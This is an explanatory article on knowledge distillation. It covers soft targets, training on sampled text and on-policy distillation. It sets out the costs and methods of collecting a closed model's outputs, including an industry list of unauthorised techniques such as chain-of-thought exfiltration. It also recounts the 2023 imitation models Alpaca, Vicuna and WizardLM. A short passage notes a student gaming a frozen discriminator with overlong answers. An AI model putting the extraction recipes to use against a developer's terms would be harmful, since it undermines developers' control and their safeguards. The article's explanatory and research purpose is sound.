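# Training on a released AI model's outputs: how capabilities spread by distillation and whether the spread can be contained

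## How does one model learn from another model's outputs?

Distillation is the practice of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Researchers devised the technique to compress large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and developers still commonly use it that way. But anyone who can put questions to a released model can also save the answers and train a second model on them, which transfers some of the ability to a system that the original developer does not control. When that developer forbids it, the practice is called unauthorised distillation. Companies whose models are distilled without permission prefer stronger terms, such as "distillation attacks" or "adversarial distillation".

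### Weights, access and training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one more or less at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It computes the probabilities using its weights, a very long list of numbers adjusted gradually during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

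Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which customers' programs use to send requests to the model. A request and its response together are called an exchange. Some customers use a proxy service, a reseller that passes their requests along through accounts it controls. A developer that runs a model itself can safeguard it with filters and monitoring, in addition to training it to refuse harmful tasks.

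Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns language and general knowledge by predicting the next token across a very large amount of text. Developers can then train that model further or start from someone else's, and the model they start from is called the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The most common form of distillation is supervised fine-tuning on examples that another model wrote. The model trained on those examples, called the student, is a derivative model, a term that also covers models made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing existing ones. A model's lineage is the record of which models it came from.

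Distillation differs from stealing the weights. A thief who copies the weights gets the teacher itself, including abilities that nobody has tested, but has to break into a server or bribe someone to get them. Distillation produces a student with its own weights, often in a network of a different size, and the student learns only what the collected answers show. It requires only the access that the developer sells to every customer.

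### Soft targets

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean at Google. It built on work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who had compressed a group of models into a single small one. Hinton and his colleagues thought people had been slow to pursue the idea because they tend to identify a model's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how the knowledge could move into a network of a different shape. If the knowledge is instead the mapping from inputs to outputs, a quite different set of weights can hold it too.

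Outputs also contain information about the wrong answers. A model that classifies photographs gives a picture of a BMW a high probability of being a BMW, a tiny one of being a garbage truck, and a far smaller one of being a carrot. An ordinary training label contains only "BMW". The student can also learn that BMWs are more like garbage trucks than like carrots if it trains on the teacher's full set of probabilities, which Hinton and his co-authors called soft targets.

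The trouble is that a confident teacher's small probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect training. The remedy is a setting called temperature. A network first computes a raw score zᵢ for each option and then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the raw scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot (invented numbers). At T = 1, the probabilities are 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At T = 5, they are 70%, 21% and 9%. The order is the same, but the two smaller probabilities are now large enough for the student to learn from.

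The student trains at the same raised temperature to match these numbers. Its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities q and its own probabilities p:

loss = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

For a given q, this is smallest when p equals q. Hinton and colleagues got better results by adding a second term for the correct labels, computed at temperature T = 1 and given less weight. They also multiplied the soft-target term by T², because its gradient shrinks as 1/T² as T rises.

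"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" shows how much a small network can learn this way, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one, the student, made 146 when trained normally and without the teacher's safeguards against overfitting, but only 74 when trained to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits, such as 2s and 8s that looked a bit like a 3.

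For a language model, the same loss compares the teacher's probabilities for the next token with the student's at every position in a text, and the results are added up. This requires the teacher's full list of probabilities at each position, which people who hold the weights have and API customers usually do not. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the common terms "white-box distillation" for training with access to the teacher's internal probabilities or states, and "black-box distillation" for training with access only to its text. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) explains that matching probabilities directly also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, which models from different companies mostly don't do.

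### Learning from text alone

So an outsider typically has prompts and answers. The loss is then the sum of the student's negative log-probabilities on the tokens the teacher wrote:

loss = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The lower that probability, the more the token adds to the sum, and a token with a probability near 1 adds almost nothing. Only the answer's tokens are counted. *SODA* (2026) describes training this way as the dominant approach to black-box distillation.

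Training on sampled text looks like a poor substitute for training on soft targets, because the teacher computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, but the student's training data includes only the token that was sampled. Why would training on those samples move the student towards the teacher's whole distribution?

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, supply the argument. They worked on machine translation and wanted a student to match the teacher's probabilities over entire sentences rather than word by word. The ideal loss is

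loss = −Σ q(y) log p(y)

with the sum running over every possible sentence y. No computer can add that up. But a sum of values weighted by q is just an average over sentences drawn from q, that is, over sentences the teacher writes. Collect enough of the teacher's text, average the student's negative log-probability on it, and the result approaches the ideal loss. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from an American AI company, makes the same point about current models: sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and leads to the same objective.

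The average splits into two parts:

average loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) measures how unpredictable the teacher's outputs are and does not depend on the student. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Lowering the average loss therefore moves the student's distribution closer to the teacher's.

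A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, the tokens "Yes" and "No", and the teacher answers "Yes" 80% of the time. The student never sees the figure of 80%, only one answer after another. With natural logarithms, its loss looks like this:

| Student's probability of "Yes" | Loss on a "Yes" | Loss on a "No" | Average loss over many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
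| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |

The average loss is lowest when the student gives "Yes" a probability of exactly 0.80. A student that put all its probability on "Yes" would have a slightly lower loss on each "Yes" but a much higher loss on each "No". During training, each observed token pushes the student towards that token, with a force equal to one minus the probability the student already gave it. At 0.80, a "Yes" pushes the probability of "Yes" up with force 0.2 and appears 80% of the time, while a "No" pushes it down with force 0.8 and appears 20% of the time. Both products are 0.16, so the pushes cancel on average and the student stays at 0.80.

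Learning from text takes more data than learning from soft targets. The teacher's probabilities would have shown the 80% directly, whereas the share observed in 100 sampled answers will typically be off by about four percentage points, and in 10,000 by less than half a point. Sampling is least reliable for rare alternatives, and something the teacher would write once in a million times will probably never appear in the collection. In practice, nobody asks the same question 10,000 times, so the averaging happens across many different prompts that call for similar continuations, and the student has to generalise from one to the next.

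Instead of sampling, Kim and Rush trained the student on a single translation per sentence, the best one they found by searching the teacher's likely outputs. In their German–English measurements, that translation accounted for just 1.3% of the teacher's total probability on average. Yet their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss of quality, which suggests that even a quite rough match between the distributions can be useful.

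*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* describes another drawback of using text to train models that operate websites. The text mixes the teacher's decisions, such as which button to click, with its phrasing and tone. The loss weights all tokens equally, so a small student uses part of its limited capacity to learn to sound like the teacher.

### From prompts to a finished student

Chi and colleagues at Microsoft Research published the settings for their experiment, so it is a useful example of the whole process. They first chose 200,000 prompts from a cleaned-up public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The choice of prompts matters because the student can only pick up abilities that the prompts bring out. Someone who wanted a student that could code would collect programming tasks instead.

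The next step is to collect the teacher's answers. The team sent each prompt to GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model available only as a service, and stored its responses. Most builders then filter out duplicates, refusals and answers that broke off halfway. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, they also remove wrong answers. After filtering, the student learns to match the distribution of the teacher's better answers rather than its full distribution, which is usually what the builders want.

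The next step was to fine-tune the students, five open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with between 3 and 14 billion weights. Each went through the data three times in batches of 256 examples, for a total of about 2,400 weight updates, which is a small training run by industry standards.

The last step is to evaluate the student on prompts it has not trained on. Chi and colleagues held back 500 prompts from their own collection and added three outside test sets to see whether any gain carried over to other kinds of question. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, scored the answers against references it had generated, and human annotators also compared some of them. The human comparisons are a useful check because an automatic judge from the same company as the teacher may be biased toward the teacher's kind of answer. How much ability students gain in such experiments varies a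 good deal.

### Traces, grades and new tasks

Besides its final answers, a teacher's most sought-after output is its reasoning trace (or chain of thought), the step-by-step text it writes before answering. If the teacher returns only "42", the student has one or two tokens to learn from and no indication of how to get there. A trace of several thousand tokens gives the student a training target at every step of the method. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, includes intermediate reasoning steps as well as answers in its definition of what distillers collect.

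A teacher model can also grade the student's attempts. Reinforcement learning requires a score for each attempt, and no simple program can score an essay or a legal argument. A strong model can read the attempt and return a mark or a description of what is wrong with it. The student then learns from the teacher's judgement without imitating its text.

A teacher model can also write the tasks that the student trains on. From a handful of examples, it can produce thousands of new tasks, with tests that check solutions automatically if needed. Stanford's Alpaca, an early imitation model from 2023, got most of its tasks from a teacher model.

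The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) lists five methods that it regards as common in unauthorised distillation. The Forum is an industry body whose members include the leading American developers, so this is the view of the companies that complain of the practice. Three of the five concern reasoning:

- *Chain-of-thought exfiltration*: asking the model for its reasoning on hard problems and collecting prompts, traces and answers together.
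- *Chain-of-thought critiquing*: submitting candidate reasoning and asking the model to criticise and improve it.
- *Chain-of-thought autograding*: having the model grade answers and explain its marking in full, criteria included.
- *Synthetic data generation*: the plain recipe of prompts in, answers out, then fine-tuning.
- *Prompt generation for reinforcement learning*: sending the same prompts to teacher and student, and training a further model to tell their answers apart.

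The last name is a little misleading, because the Forum uses it to describe a contest between the student and a detector more than the writing of prompts. Chi and colleagues developed this contest in detail. The brief also concedes that every method on the list has harmless uses, which makes detection hard. For example, a teacher who wants an essay graded with reasons sends much the same request as a distiller.

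### On-policy distillation

When a student model trains on its teacher's text, it only practices continuing what the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, its training examples haven't prepared it to continue from there, and it makes more errors. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls this a train-test mismatch. The problem gets worse as answers get longer.

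In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher then grades each step. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model's way of acting, and "on-policy" means that the model trains on its own behaviour. Thinking Machines Lab compares the training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and learning only whether you won. Ordinary distillation is like watching a grandmaster make excellent moves in positions a beginner never reaches. On-policy distillation is like playing your own game while a coach rates every move on a scale from "blunder" to "brilliant".

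In practice, the student writes an answer, and the teacher then runs over that answer and computes, at each position, what probability it would have given to the token the student chose. Each token earns a reward:

reward = log q(token) − log p(token)

where q is again the teacher's probability and p the student's. Take the student from the table that answers "Yes" and "No" equally often, with a teacher at 80% and 20%. A "Yes" earns log 0.8 − log 0.5, or about +0.47. A "No" earns log 0.2 − log 0.5, or about −0.92. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded token more likely, and when the student reaches 80% both rewards are zero. In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic. The heavy penalties fall on the words where its reasoning took the wrong turn. The final answer is wrong too, but goes unpunished,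 because after everything before it that answer was entirely predictable.

Averaged over the student's own text, this procedure minimises KL(p ‖ q), the divergence from the table's example with the two models swapped. The swap matters when the student is too small to copy everything. Training on the teacher's text penalises the student for missing anything the teacher might write, so it covers the full range of the teacher's behaviour but imitates it less accurately. The on-policy version instead penalises writing what the teacher would not, which concentrates the student on the behaviour it can reproduce. The method also takes little compute. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, who used it to reach a higher score on a mathematics test with 1,800 hours of processor time than reinforcement learning had reached with 17,920. *Rethinking On-Policy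 Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds, however, that better scores alone do not make a teacher effective. The two models need compatible ways of reasoning, and the teacher must offer abilities that the student has not already met in training.

To use this method, an outsider needs the probabilities that the teacher assigns to text it did not write. Someone who holds the weights can compute them in a single pass, but an API that returns only text does not provide them. Differences between tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, used to be a second obstacle, but *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) and *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) both extend the method to models that cut text differently. This lets outsiders use open-weight teachers from other model families, but not closed teachers, whose probabilities are still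 unavailable.

Researchers have found substitutes that can be used with closed teachers. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists three: asking the teacher for scores in words, writing a marking scheme for each prompt, and training a discriminator. Chi and colleagues use a discriminator. They first fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. Then they train a second network, the discriminator, to score the teacher's answers higher than the student's, and use its score as the student's reward. The discriminator keeps training as the student improves. When they froze it instead, the student learned to exploit its weaknesses within about 300 steps and produced very long answers. When both kept training, the students beat ordinary fine-tuning on every test set they tried.

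An API customer can therefore still train on-policy without the teacher's probabilities, but more slowly. The feedback is less detailed, because a discriminator gives one score for a whole answer, while a teacher with open weights scores every token.

### What it costs

The price of collecting a model's outputs is easy to work out. Thinking Machines Lab mentions students trained on 800,000 samples from R1, a reasoning model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so that is a realistic size for a serious collection. We can assume 200 tokens per prompt and 5,000 per answer, including reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, reports the same prices for OpenAI's strongest model.

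- Answers: 800,000 × 5,000 = 4 billion tokens, at $40 per million: $160,000
- Prompts: 800,000 × 200 = 160 million tokens, at $8 per million: $1,280

That comes to about $161,000. Traces of 20,000 tokens would raise the cost to around $640,000. Using OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, at a quarter of the price, would instead reduce the $161,000 to about $40,000.

Training the student itself can cost very little. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that fine-tuning a student with 8 billion weights on 400,000 examples takes 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. That would cost roughly $500 to $2,000 at the processor speeds and rental prices that Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Training a student fifty times as large would cost about fifty times as much.

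Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released. Tom's Hardware puts a single Meta flagship of that period at $170 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, puts the most expensive run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars. The $161,000 is about a thousandth of the Meta figure and a three-thousandth of the OpenAI figure.

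Those ratios somewhat overstate how much distillation saves. The student has to start from a base model that someone paid to pre-train, and the distillation cost excludes discarded answers and failed attempts. Providers of reasoning models also typically hide the full traces, so the customer may not get the 5,000 tokens that make the data valuable. Most importantly, the two costs are not for the same result, since the student is not guaranteed to match its teacher. But the ratios also leave out a saving. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, ten times the cost of the final runs, and that most of the rest went on experiments and other research. A follower who can see what worked can skip part of that research.

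### Authorised uses

Most of the methods above came from uncontroversial work. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or when the teacher is an open model whose licence permits it.

Within companies, distillation is usually a way to get a smaller or faster model. Hinton and colleagues distilled ten speech-recognition models into one that kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by combining the ten and needed a tenth of the computing to run. Developers now also use distillation to combine the skills of different models. The team behind the programming model KAT-Coder-V2 trained five specialist models, then used on-policy distillation to merge their skills into a single student. Fu, Huang and colleagues find the same technique, or close variants, in public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, all Chinese open-weight models.

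Some models' licences allow others to train on their outputs. OpenThoughts-3, a public collection of reasoning problems with worked answers, consists of text from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may download the collection and train on it, as Thinking Machines Lab did for its own experiments. The fine-tuning would have been the same if the answers had come from a model whose owner forbids training on its outputs.

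## What did Alpaca and the other imitation models of 2023 show?

At the start of 2023, the best models for answering questions and following instructions were commercial services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Researchers could get the weights of some base models, but a model that has only been pre-trained may respond to a question with more questions. In March, a Stanford University team used an OpenAI model's answers to turn one of these base models into a usable assistant for less than $600. Other groups followed within weeks. Their models are all obsolete now, but most of the builders published their data sources, costs and test results, so these cases are easier to examine than the disputed cases that came later.

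### How Stanford built Alpaca

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) announced Alpaca in a blog post dated 13 March. They started from LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-weight model that Meta had recently made available to researchers who applied for it. For less than $500 in API fees, they collected 52,000 instructions with answers from a teacher model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which belonged to the GPT-3.5 generation. Fine-tuning LLaMA on this data took three hours on eight A100 processors, computing time that cost less than $100 at most cloud providers.

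The examples are mostly short and ordinary. In a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, one instruction is "Give three tips for staying healthy". The teacher's answer recommends a balanced diet, regular exercise and enough sleep. About 40% of the entries also include an input, such as an article to summarise, according to Stanford's code repository.

Nobody at Stanford wrote 52,000 instructions. The team adapted a method that Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had published three months earlier, which gets a language model to write the tasks as well as the answers. It starts with a pool of 175 seed tasks written by people, each with one worked example, and then repeats four steps:

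1. Draw eight instructions at random from the pool, normally six written by people and two that the model wrote in earlier rounds.
2. Number them Task 1 to Task 8, add "Task 9:" and let the model continue the list.
3. Have the model write an answer to each new instruction, along with any input it needs, after showing it worked examples of other tasks.
4. Discard malformed entries and near-duplicates, and add the rest to the pool.

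Suppose the eight instructions include "Sort the given list ascendingly" and a request for an email turning down a job offer. The model might continue with "Sort the given list descendingly" and "Write an email asking a landlord to fix the heating" (both invented here). The filter compares each new instruction with every existing one using ROUGE-L, a score for how many words two texts share in the same order, and rejects anything that scores 0.7 or more. It drops the new sorting task, which shares four of its five words with the old one and so scores 0.8. The landlord email passes and may be one of the eight examples in a later round, when the model may then generate a request for a complaint to a phone company.

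Wang and colleagues expanded their 175 tasks into 52,445 this way for about $600. One of them checked a random sample of 200 and judged 92% of the instructions to be valid tasks, but only 58% of the answers to be acceptable. Training on the data still improved the model, and most of the improvement came from the first 16,000 instructions.

In that original work, GPT-3 was both teacher and student. It could barely follow instructions at first, but learned to do so from its own output. Wang and colleagues also had text-davinci-003 rewrite all the answers, and a GPT-3 trained on the rewritten set did 10% better in human evaluation. They described this as distillation. The Stanford team relied on distillation entirely, using text-davinci-003 to write both the tasks and the answers. They cut the cost by requesting 20 instructions at a time and using only one example of each.

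### Ninety wins to eighty-nine

Five of the student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, in pairs, without knowing which model had written which. The prompts came from a test set by Wang and colleagues that covered everyday tasks such as drafting emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

The Stanford team was surprised by the result and warned that the evaluation was limited in scale and diversity. With 179 verdicts, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so Alpaca's true win rate could have been anywhere from 43% to 58%. The tasks were also easy. The developers of Vicuna, a rival model, objected that good chatbots could all handle this test set, so people had trouble seeing differences between them. Alpaca also seemed to be less accurate than its teacher. The Stanford team found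 that it made things up more often, and gave the example of Alpaca naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it had not been since 1974. The comparison is decent evidence that people liked Alpaca's short answers to everyday requests about as much as the teacher's, but it is little evidence of how the two compare on harder work.

The $600 also leaves out the cost of pre-training LLaMA, which was the largest expense. Pre-training LLaMA 7B took 82,000 processor-hours, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), while fine-tuning Alpaca took 24, about 1/3,400 as many. In The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the Stanford faculty on the project, said he thought that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA, that the base model was "still a key bottleneck", and that the work would not change the competition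 between companies.

Others were more alarmed. The AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a comment quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Alpaca*, that people did not realise "what a big deal it is". The two views can be reconciled. OpenAI had paid many annotators to write instructions and answers, and Alpaca showed that an outsider could get a rough equivalent of that work for a few hundred dollars, though the outsider still needed somebody else's base model.

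### What stayed public after the demo closed

Stanford also put a demo of Alpaca online, which filtered harmful content and watermarked the outputs so that others could detect them. The team took it down on 21 March, eight days after the announcement. They wrote that the demo had mostly achieved its goal of sharing the research, and cited "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters". Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs* gave Alpaca's false statements as another reason, though the team's notice did not mention them.

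The materials for making another Alpaca stayed online. The 52,000 examples fit in one 21.7-megabyte file, as Willison noted, and the code for generating data and training the model was also public. The team held back the weights while it asked Meta for permission. It later released a "weight diff", the numbers to add to LLaMA's weights to get Alpaca's. This kept the release within Meta's licence but did little to restrict access, because LLaMA's weights had already leaked on BitTorrent.

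By the end of March, Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate, had published a replication called Alpaca-LoRA. LoRA reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by freezing the base model's weights and training a small set of extra ones. Alpaca-LoRA's public demo was running after Stanford had closed the official one. According to its documentation, the model could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card. By 2 April, more than 2,400 people had made their own copies of Stanford's repository. RepositoryStats' *tatsu-lab / stanford_alpaca* later counted 4,053.

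Taori and colleagues had foreseen much of this, writing in the announcement that users could get around the filter and watermark by training their own models. They also argued that the recipe was so simple that releasing the data and code added little risk once they had described it. They accepted that the recipe could help bad actors but thought the benefits to researchers were greater. Closing the demo affected only the copy Stanford was running.

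### Vicuna and the 90% claim

The best known of Alpaca's successors was Vicuna, announced on 30 March by LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and other universities. LMSYS collected about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT, so it did not need to pay OpenAI for answers. The conversations contained real requests, often had several turns, and were much longer than Alpaca's examples. Training cost about $140 for the version with 7 billion weights and $300 for the one with 13 billion.

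LMSYS advertised Vicuna as having more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To get this figure, LMSYS used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to write most of the test and mark the answers. For each of 80 questions, GPT-4 compared Vicuna's answer with another model's and scored each out of ten. Vicuna 13B totalled 638 points against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. LMSYS attached an asterisk to the claim and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", but the percentage was repeated more widely than the caveat.

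The full scores show how little the percentage means:

| Opponent | Opponent's score | Vicuna's score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca 13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

LLaMA, with no instruction training, got 74% of Vicuna's score. Even a weak model could score high on this scale, so Vicuna's 92% of ChatGPT's points is far from 92% of its ability. GPT-4's scores also depended on which two models it was comparing. Vicuna's answers to the same 80 questions earned 704 points when compared with Alpaca's and 638 when compared with ChatGPT's, a difference of 66 points, which is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. LMSYS found Vicuna weak at code and mathematics, and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging either. GPT-4 was also made by OpenAI, as was ChatGPT, the model Vicuna was trained to imitate.

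### GPT4All, Koala and WizardLM

The company Nomic AI aimed for quantity with GPT4All. Between 20 and 26 March, its team sent about a million prompts from public collections to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model that powered ChatGPT's free version at the time. They then discarded more than half of the results, including refusals, malformed answers and one whole collection of prompts that had produced mostly one-word replies, which left 437,605 examples. Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues report in *GPT4All* that they spent $500 on the API and $800 on processors, including failed runs. Repeating only the final training run would have cost $100.

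Nomic's main claim was that GPT4All had lower perplexity than Alpaca-LoRA on the test tasks from *Self-Instruct*. Perplexity is lower, and therefore better, when a model assigns higher probability to a given text, here the reference answers. It is a weak test of an assistant, since a model can assign high probability to a good answer and still write a bad one. The way Nomic released the model probably mattered more than its perplexity. Nomic compressed it to run on an ordinary computer and published it with all of the data and code.

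Koala, from Berkeley, followed in early April. Its developers described it as a dialogue model for academic research and released the difference between its weights and LLaMA's. According to the model card on Hugging Face's *Koala* page, use of the model was subject to OpenAI's terms for generated data and Meta's licence.

The WizardLM team, some of them at Microsoft, thought the instructions in these collections were too easy. Their method, Evol-Instruct, asks a model to rewrite an instruction to make it a bit harder, for example by adding a constraint or requiring more steps of reasoning. "Give three tips for staying healthy" might become the same request for someone who works nights and can't afford a gym. The method can also ask the model to write a new, rarer task in the same field. *WizardLM* (2023) describes using ChatGPT to put Alpaca's 52,000 instructions through four rounds of Evol-Instruct,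 which took 624,000 API requests and produced 250,000 instructions. The team trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of them, to match the size of Vicuna's dataset. Training took 70 hours on eight V100 processors.

Ten human annotators then compared the models on 218 new questions. They preferred ChatGPT to WizardLM overall, by 40.8% to 28.0%, with the rest ties, but they preferred WizardLM on the hardest questions, by 42.9% to 35.0%. It would be odd for a student model to do worse than its teacher on ordinary questions but better on difficult ones. One possible explanation is that the team, which also put together the test, had built the training data to resemble the test's difficult questions. Another is that annotators find it harder to spot mistakes in long answers to difficult questions. *WizardLM* does not establish which explanation is right, and the hard questions were only part of a small test.

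### Licences and Dolly 2.0

Most of these models came with two sets of restrictions. Meta licensed LLaMA for non-commercial research only, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing ones. Stanford cited both when it banned commercial use of Alpaca, and it also released the 52,000 examples under a non-commercial licence. Nobody had tested whether OpenAI could legally enforce its terms, as Yudkowsky pointed out in a remark that The Stanford Daily quoted, but few companies wanted to build a product that depended on the answer.

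Nomic found a great deal of demand for a version of GPT4All that businesses could use, so it repeated the training on GPT-J, an older open model whose licence allows commercial use. *GPT4All*, a later history of the project (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023), attributes the change to LLaMA's licence. Changing the base model solved only half of the problem, because the training answers still came from OpenAI's model.

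The software company Databricks had the same difficulty with its first Dolly model, released on 24 March, because it used Alpaca's training data. Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023) reported in *Hello Dolly* that 30 minutes of training on one machine could make a 6-billion-weight model follow instructions. The model was again GPT-J, which dated from 2021, so the technique did not depend on LLaMA. Willison (2023) called the reuse of "license-encumbered" examples a shame and expected somebody to make a free replacement soon.

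Databricks built Dolly 2.0 in under three weeks. It recruited 5,000 employees to help write about 15,000 requests and responses, then used them to train Pythia, an open model with 12 billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. As Willison (2023) noted at the release on 12 April, the training set was not derived from GPT-3, and Databricks published it under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use. Databricks said in its documentation that Dolly 2.0 was not state of the art, though it followed instructions surprisingly well for a model built on Pythia. That performance could be enough for a company that mainly wanted to avoid a legal dispute.

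### The same tests for everyone

Each team had picked its own test, so their claims can't be compared with each other. The later history of GPT4All is more useful here, because it gives results for nearly all of these models, and for their base models, on the same seven benchmarks. These cover reading comprehension, science questions and common-sense reasoning. The averages are:

| Model | Source of training answers | Base model's average | Average after fine-tuning |
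|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | text-davinci-003 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 61.0 |
| WizardLM 7B | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| GPT4All 7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61.0 | 60.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | ChatGPT | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Dolly 2.0 12B | Databricks employees | 58.9 | 58.4 |

Koala 13B scored 62.0, a point below LLaMA 13B. Alpaca's teacher, text-davinci-003, scored 75.7. Alpaca had tied with its teacher in the blind comparison, but on these tests it closed only about a tenth of the gap between LLaMA and the teacher.

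Dolly 2.0's average hardly moved either, even though people wrote its training answers, so the small changes in the other models' averages may not mean that imitation fails. Benchmarks like these mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and barely measure how well a model follows instructions, which is what the training examples taught. Most likely, a modest set of general examples made a base model much more pleasant to use but left its knowledge about the same, whoever wrote the examples. Berkeley researchers who studied imitation directly later in 2023 also found that the students mostly copied their teachers' style.

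Scores rose after that spring. Nomic's later Snoozy model, trained on 739,259 examples including Dolly's, averaged 65.3, 2.3 points above its base, LLaMA 13B. By August, Nous-Hermes, another open model, had reached 68.8.

### Where Alpaca's data is still in use

Alpaca's examples are now used mainly as a convenient standard data set. The fine-tuning library torchtune has built-in support for them (PyTorch, *alpaca_dataset*), so a developer can load them with one line of code to check that a training setup works. They are long out of date as a way to improve a model's abilities. Stanford's training code cut examples off at 512 tokens, including the prompt, while the reasoning traces that distillers now want can run to thousands.

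Alpaca's answers became outdated sooner than its instructions. By April 2023, the WizardLM team had replaced text-davinci-003's responses with ChatGPT's but kept Alpaca's instructions as a starting point. Researchers have since kept developing methods for generating instructions, and they no longer need a closed model to do it. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) argues for using small models to rewrite instructions. *REFINE-AF* (2025) starts from the same 175 seed tasks that Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022, but uses open-weight models from Meta and Mistral to generate new ones. Producing 15,000 instructions took about 20 days.

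## How much of the teacher's ability does the student gain?

Alpaca matched its teacher in a blind comparison but barely improved on its base model in standard tests. Researchers have disagreed since then about which result better represents distillation. In May 2023, the Berkeley group behind Koala concluded that imitation copies a model's style but little of its knowledge. In January 2025, DeepSeek released small models that had learned competition mathematics from a much larger model through fine-tuning alone. Both findings are correct, because they concern different abilities and training data.

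### Style without the facts

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base models GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Most of the data came from ShareGPT, the site that had supplied Vicuna's conversations. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, and rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

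However, training on the general conversations did not raise scores above the base model's on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), Natural Questions (facts found in Wikipedia) or HumanEval (short programming tasks). Adding more of this data left the scores flat or lowered them, while scores rose steadily with the size of the base model.

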